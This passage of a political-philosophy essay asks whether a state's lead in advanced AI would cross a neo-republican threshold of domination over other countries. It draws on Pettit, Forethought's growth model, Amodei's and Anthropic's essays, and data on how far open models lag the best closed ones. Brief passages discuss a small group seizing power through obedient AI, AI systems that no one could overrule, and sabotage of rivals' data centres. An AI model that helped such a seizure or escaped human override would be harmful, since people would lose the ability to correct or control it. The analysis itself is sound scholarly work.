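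Keeping the leader below the line doesn't make every country free. A leader at 10 might bully the country of strength 2 while the others decide that a fight isn't worth it, which is roughly what happened to Nicaragua. So the coalition test can't replace the straight-talk test, which is about whether a people has enough protection to count as free. The coalition test identifies the point past which weaker states couldn't protect themselves even if they agreed that they should.

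Neo-republicans accept existing domination because they can't yet remove it, and they hope that coalitions, agencies and better rules will reduce it over time. If one state grew strong enough to defeat any coalition, it could also ignore any agency or rule. A theorist who accepts some domination on the condition that people can work to reduce it therefore has a principled reason to reject domination that would stop them from doing so.

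The theorist's objection to a hegemon might still be outweighed. Almost anyone would choose a hegemon over a nuclear war. But she would count the loss of every future chance to reduce domination against the hegemon, and no amount of domination in the present order has caused that loss.

### Is a blurred line still a line?

Nobody could say exactly where this line falls. It depends on how reliable allies are, which weapons they have and how much they care about one another, all of which can change within a year. An opponent might object that if nobody can locate the line, it doesn't exist. On this view, if a leader at 10 is acceptable, then so is one at 10.1, then 10.2, and so on past 13, with no single step that anyone could condemn.

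This reasoning would also prove that there is no limit to the weight a bridge can bear. Adding a kilogram to a safe load never seems to make the difference, and engineers don't know exactly which kilogram would bring the bridge down. They still post a limit, well below the load at which they think the bridge might collapse, and drivers have to obey it even though a slightly heavier lorry would almost certainly get across. The exact limit is partly a matter of convention, but enough weight really would bring the bridge down.

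States have a similar reason to set their limit early. Worrying too soon about a leader at 9 would waste some money on an alliance and annoy a country that meant no harm, but if they worry too late about a leader at 14, they may not get another chance. Unlike a bridge, which doesn't respond to signs, a leader that sees others combining against it may build up its strength faster, and a limit it considers unfair could provoke what it was meant to prevent. States would have to weigh these risks when choosing how to respond, but the limit would still be real.

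The response can also vary along the scale. Pettit suggests in a footnote that a government may have to meet a higher standard before revolution is out of place than before foreign intervention is. A government could then be bad enough to justify a revolt by its citizens but not an invasion. Similarly, weaker countries might ask a leader at 8 to accept inspections and binding arbitration, start planning a joint defence when it reached 9, and treat 10 as an emergency.

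## Would AI hegemony cross the threshold?

A state has AI hegemony if its lead in advanced AI lets it interfere with any other state without effective resistance. Nobody seems to have asked in print whether such a state would cross a neo-republican threshold. The closest work deals with other kinds of power. *Digital Domination* (2025) draws on Skinner and Pettit to argue that algorithms give technology companies and foreign parties influence over people and elections that existing institutions can't hold to account. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Pettit's test to a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. Applying the threshold to a leading state extends neo-republican views to a case their proponents have not discussed, and Pettit or Lovett might not accept the result.

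A hegemon would cross the coalition threshold by definition, since no group of other states could outmatch it. It is harder to say what kind of lead in AI would make a state a hegemon.

### How big a lead, and in what?

According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States holds about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against 15 per cent for China and 5 per cent for the European Union. Yet some countries can still resist the United States. Russia and China have nuclear weapons, and when China restricted exports of rare-earth metals in 2025, some American manufacturers soon ran short.

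Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why having the best model should matter more than factories, energy, minerals and allies. These are the right questions, because having a model that writes slightly better code than its rivals does not give its owner power over anyone's taxes.

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, with millions of artificial experts working on weapons, drones and intelligence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he compares a country with such AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. If he is right, a lead of a few years might be enough for hegemony. But he gives no calculation, and a country three years behind in AI would still have its missiles.

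The present lead is shorter than that. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and argues that tighter export controls might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. AI hegemony therefore depends on AI becoming much more powerful and on the leader turning it into military or economic strength before the others catch up, and neither is certain.

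### Who wants one side to lead?

In October 2024 Amodei published an essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", which favoured a lead for a coalition of democracies. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* describes the future in the essay as perhaps securing the "long-term hegemony of Western democracies". The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei and the RAND Corporation call it the "entente", while others privately call it "hegemony". In early 2025 Amodei wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Murrell 2025, *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*).

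His later proposals put more weight on safety. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models without giving up the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, calls for the United States to coordinate with China on safety and keep its export controls, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

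Amodei wants a group of democracies to lead, with each country keeping full authority over its own affairs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a dominance doctrine that goes further, according to which the first state to build a superintelligence could forcibly stop every other country's AI programme. Some critics see little difference between the two positions. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* calling Amodei's September plan an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

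### Outgrowing every coalition

In the earlier illustration, four countries with a combined strength of 13 could not outmatch a leader of strength 14, which had just over half of the total. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reaches nearly the same threshold using economics in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). It asks whether a country could become powerful enough to dominate the world just by growing faster than everyone else, and calls its conclusions tentative.

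Economies have mostly grown at steady rates, so an economy eight times the size of another tends to stay eight times its size. AI that could do both mental and physical work might change this. A country could spend its output on more artificial workers, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger, and the largest would increase its lead. Forethought models this with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output, *t* is time and *k* determines how quickly growth speeds up.

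Suppose a leading bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output, and the remaining countries trade with one another but not with the bloc. Under the formula, the bloc's output becomes infinite at some date. That is impossible in a real economy, but the results before that date show how the gap between the bloc and the other countries would widen.

| Share of the time to that date | Leading bloc's output | Everyone else's output | Bloc's share of the total |
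|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| One half | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| Nine-tenths | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| Ninety-nine hundredths | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

A bloc that started with 40 per cent of world output would fall behind instead, so the dividing line is half. The United States has about 25 per cent. Forethought thinks that a lead in AI might raise this to about 70 per cent, if the American share grew as Britain's did in the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

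In this scenario the leader doesn't have to attack or threaten anyone, and the table shows the others' output nearly tripling. But the leader's power over them keeps growing, so they would become less free even as they got richer.

A state can lead in output without leading in military strength, and other countries might act before the gap became too wide. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. They propose to treat this threat as a deterrent, like nuclear retaliation, and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If it works, it would keep any state from crossing the threshold, but it can work only while rivals can still reach the leader's data centres, and an economy that slowly pulls ahead gives them no obvious moment to strike. Most middle powers would also have to rely on a great power to carry out the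 sabotage.

How quickly an actor gains power matters as well as how much it gains. According to *Will there be an AI hegemon*, an actor can become hegemonic if its power becomes self-sustaining before the actors it threatens can recognise the danger, coordinate and respond. This fits Lovett and Pettit's view that people who could not organise themselves are only a potential team. A lead gained in two years might cross the threshold even if an alliance would have been ready to resist the same lead gained over twenty.

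### Watching every government

A state can't use its power over other governments unless it knows what they are doing. No intelligence agency has enough analysts to follow everything that nearly two hundred governments write and plan. Amodei imagines a country assigning ten million artificial experts to collecting and analysing intelligence. With that many, that country could monitor every government at once, ready to interfere but doing so only when one started to do something it opposed.

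Cheap, constant monitoring makes interference easier, which raises the intensity of domination by Pettit's measure. It probably isn't a threshold by itself, because a state that knew everything about its neighbours but couldn't do much to them would not be their master. It would mainly affect coalitions. If the leader can read the first message between countries that want to resist, it can buy off or frighten the recipient. Constant monitoring might therefore put a leader of strength 10 in about the same position as one of strength 14.

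Monitoring can also restrain a leader. The Korea Times article calls for ways to detect covert AI development and for shared monitoring of incidents. If many countries did this monitoring together, they would learn how close the leader was to the line. A neo-republican would want to know who sees the results and who can act on them.

### Depending on the leader's AI

A country might come to run its hospitals, tax office and air defences on AI systems in the leading AI power's data centres. It would have a legal right to leave, but leaving would mean switching those systems off.

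Some American proposals would encourage this kind of dependence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States offer other countries useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for computers on which they could develop their own leading models. It also wants to draw "swing states" closer to the United States. Under Amodei's plan, members of the coalition would share chips and chip-making equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries, which would make clear what countries lose by staying outside.

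By Pettit's definition, a coalition that kept its chips to itself would not interfere with anyone. But a coalition that controlled the whole supply could tell a country that it would get no chips until it changed its laws. A poor country might then join only because staying out would be too damaging, as some countries join trade bodies, and membership would not make it safe.

Amodei's assurance that members would keep authority over their own affairs would be stronger if no member could cut off another without a vote. As for countries outside the coalition, Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that democracies weaken their own claim to legitimacy if they design rules that other countries had no part in writing.

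A country that can choose between two suppliers of similar AI can threaten to switch, which limits what either can demand. If only one supplier is left, or if switching would take longer than the country could cope without AI, the country can no longer credibly threaten to leave. A leader in AI could therefore dominate the countries that depend on it well before it was strong enough to defeat everyone else together.

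### A lead that never ends

Technological leads usually fade. Forethought points out that even a country with 90 per cent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology, and other countries would then catch up. The leading country might prevent this by claiming unowned resources while it is ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the solar system's resources could stay ahead for good.

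A leader could also keep its position by stopping other countries from developing AI, as in the dominance doctrine. It would then resemble what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority at the top of the world order that can prevent any threat to its supremacy.

A country's lead in AI would cross the threshold as soon as it was large enough for that country to defeat any coalition of others, and if the lead were permanent, nobody could reverse this. A smaller lead, even a permanent one, would always leave other countries able to resist.

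### A middle power says no

Suppose a middle power taxes foreign AI companies and refuses the leading state's demand that it stop. The leading state then threatens tariffs. The table compares the middle power's options today with those it would have under an AI hegemon with a large, general and lasting lead.

| Option | Today | Under AI hegemony |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the tariffs | It loses some trade and sells more elsewhere | Other markets are tiny beside the leader's, and their governments fear it too |
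| Hold back something the leader needs | Its chip-making machines give it some leverage | The leader has learned to make its own |
| Use another country's AI | Rival models are some months behind | Rival models are years behind, or the leader has stopped them |
| Retaliate with its neighbours | They may hold together long enough to hurt the leader | The leader sees the plan early and can outmatch them all |
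| Wait | A new government or a stronger rival may help | A new government has the same power, and no rival catches up |

The middle power may well give in today. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. But threats also hurt the present leader, which loses trade, annoys allies and may drive customers to a rival. These losses limit what it can demand, and Canada was not expected to give the United States control of its budget.

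The hegemon would lose almost nothing by carrying out its threats, so only its own wishes would limit what it could ask for. It might never ask for anything, because a sensible finance minister would find out what the leader thought before proposing the tax. Even if the leader were generous and the middle power were three times as rich as before, the middle power's ministers would still have good reason to keep quiet, so the country would fail Pettit's straight-talk test.

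Nearly all of the entries in the right-hand column must be true for AI hegemony to cross the coalition threshold. If a rival's AI were only a few months behind, the leader would have to worry about driving the middle power to that rival, and the middle power's other options would regain some value. If the middle power still made chip equipment that the leader couldn't replace, the leader would have to bargain. A large AI lead that left these options open might greatly increase domination without crossing the threshold.

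### Would capability spread?

Forethought thinks the spread of technology is the main obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest, and recent evidence suggests that AI does spread quickly. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that since January the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives more recent lags: about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in October for cyber capabilities.

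These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If the same were true of Epoch's general index, the four months would be nearer eight, which is still far less than the three years in Amodei's comparison. On this evidence, a government with enough computers can run a model less than a year behind the best, and nobody is close to hegemony through better models alone.

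Having enough computers is a demanding condition, though. A country with a downloaded model and few chips can run only a few copies of it. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic also thinks that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves. And a seven-month gap could matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development.

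Forethought also expects technology to spread through trade. Even if American AI invented better robots, most of the factories and workers that could build them are in other countries, and American companies would compete to sell their services there. Foreign engineers could then take the products apart. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales for years. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying would decline once AI systems did the sensitive research, because no human would know the secrets.

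If capability spreads, no state crosses the threshold. But people who want a large lead can't easily rely on that spread. Amodei and Anthropic want to keep advanced chips from China, and to stop its laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. If these policies work, capability will spread less.

### Would a hegemon's power be temporary?

Anthropic says that the contest over AI has no point at which one side wins for good. If so, a leading state might cross the coalition threshold for a few years and then fall back below it, but other countries would still be at its mercy during those years.

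The reply also assumes that the hegemon would let its lead fade. A state able to stop other countries' AI programmes could decide how long its hegemony lasted.

### Could a hegemon bind itself?

A leading state could accept outside checks, such as submitting to an international court, letting foreign inspectors into its data centres or giving allies a vote on how it used its most powerful systems. If these checks worked, others could stop the state, so it would not be a hegemon in Pettit's sense and, on this reply, would not cross the threshold.

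The answer depends on whether the checks would hold against the state that accepted them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* makes the same point about human control of a superintelligence. Central banks can be independent without dominating anyone partly because legislators can, and sometimes do, change their mandates. But a formal right to override a much more capable agent is not enough if nobody can use it in practice. A hegemon could similarly sign a treaty that gave other countries a veto and then ignore the veto, leaving them in the position Nicaragua was in when the United States refused to comply with the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment.

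The checks that governments and companies find easiest to accept may also fail to protect the people who most need protection. Amodei wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation, and perhaps to have an off switch controlled by judges. He would ban their use inside the United States, but sees a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries. These are good protections for Americans, but they would leave other countries dependent on American judges and voters.

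A more radical idea is to build the leader's AI systems so that they refuse orders to attack other countries. This would constrain the leader only if it could not retrain the systems, replace them or switch them off. But if nobody could overrule the systems, everyone, including the leader, would depend on them instead. Other countries would also find it very difficult to verify that the leader had no way round the systems.

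Binding the leader is more plausible early, while allies still make equipment it needs. They can then insist on a real share in controlling its AI and punish it if it cheats. Once it no longer needs them, it has less reason to agree, and they have no way to enforce an agreement. If a state promises to accept checks after it has won, others have to rely on its goodwill.

### Would a worse rival win otherwise?

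Anthropic argues that if democracies don't lead in AI, the Chinese Communist Party may. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could do this work instead. China's government already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, and Anthropic fears that a Chinese lead would strengthen repression around the world. It adds that a close race would give companies on both sides less time to make their systems safe. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, had already made a similar case for a "healthy lead" by democratic allies.

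According to this reply, crossing the threshold would be justified because the alternative is worse, even if a democratic hegemon would dominate other countries. Neo-republicans can partly agree. A hegemon with independent courts, a free press and regular elections would be less likely to abuse its power. Anyone forced to choose between the two hegemons would have good reason to choose the democratic one.

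But it takes less strength to stop a rival from becoming a hegemon than to become one. Suppose the democracies have strength 9, an authoritarian rival has 8, and all other countries have 6 between them. The rival can't defeat the rest combined (15), and neither can the democracies (14), so the democracies are ahead but nobody is a hegemon. The danger of a worse rival would justify this lead and helping the remaining countries to stay strong, but it would not justify the democracies gaining strength until nobody could resist them.

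Someone who expects growth like that in Forethought's model could reply that such a balance won't last. If a small lead keeps compounding, whoever is ahead will become a hegemon, so it should be the democracies. This is the strongest case for crossing the threshold, but it depends on leads compounding faster than technology spreads, which Forethought is unsure about. The same argument would also give the democracies more reason to accept outside checks now, while other countries can still enforce them.

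The hegemon might also not remain democratic. Forethought thinks that the United States in its present form would find it hard to outgrow the rest of the world, because its companies want to sell abroad and many of its citizens would object to shutting out other democracies. A small group that had seized power could do this more easily, using obedient AI systems to run the government and block trade that spreads technology. The leading country most able to become a hegemon might therefore be one that its citizens no longer controlled.
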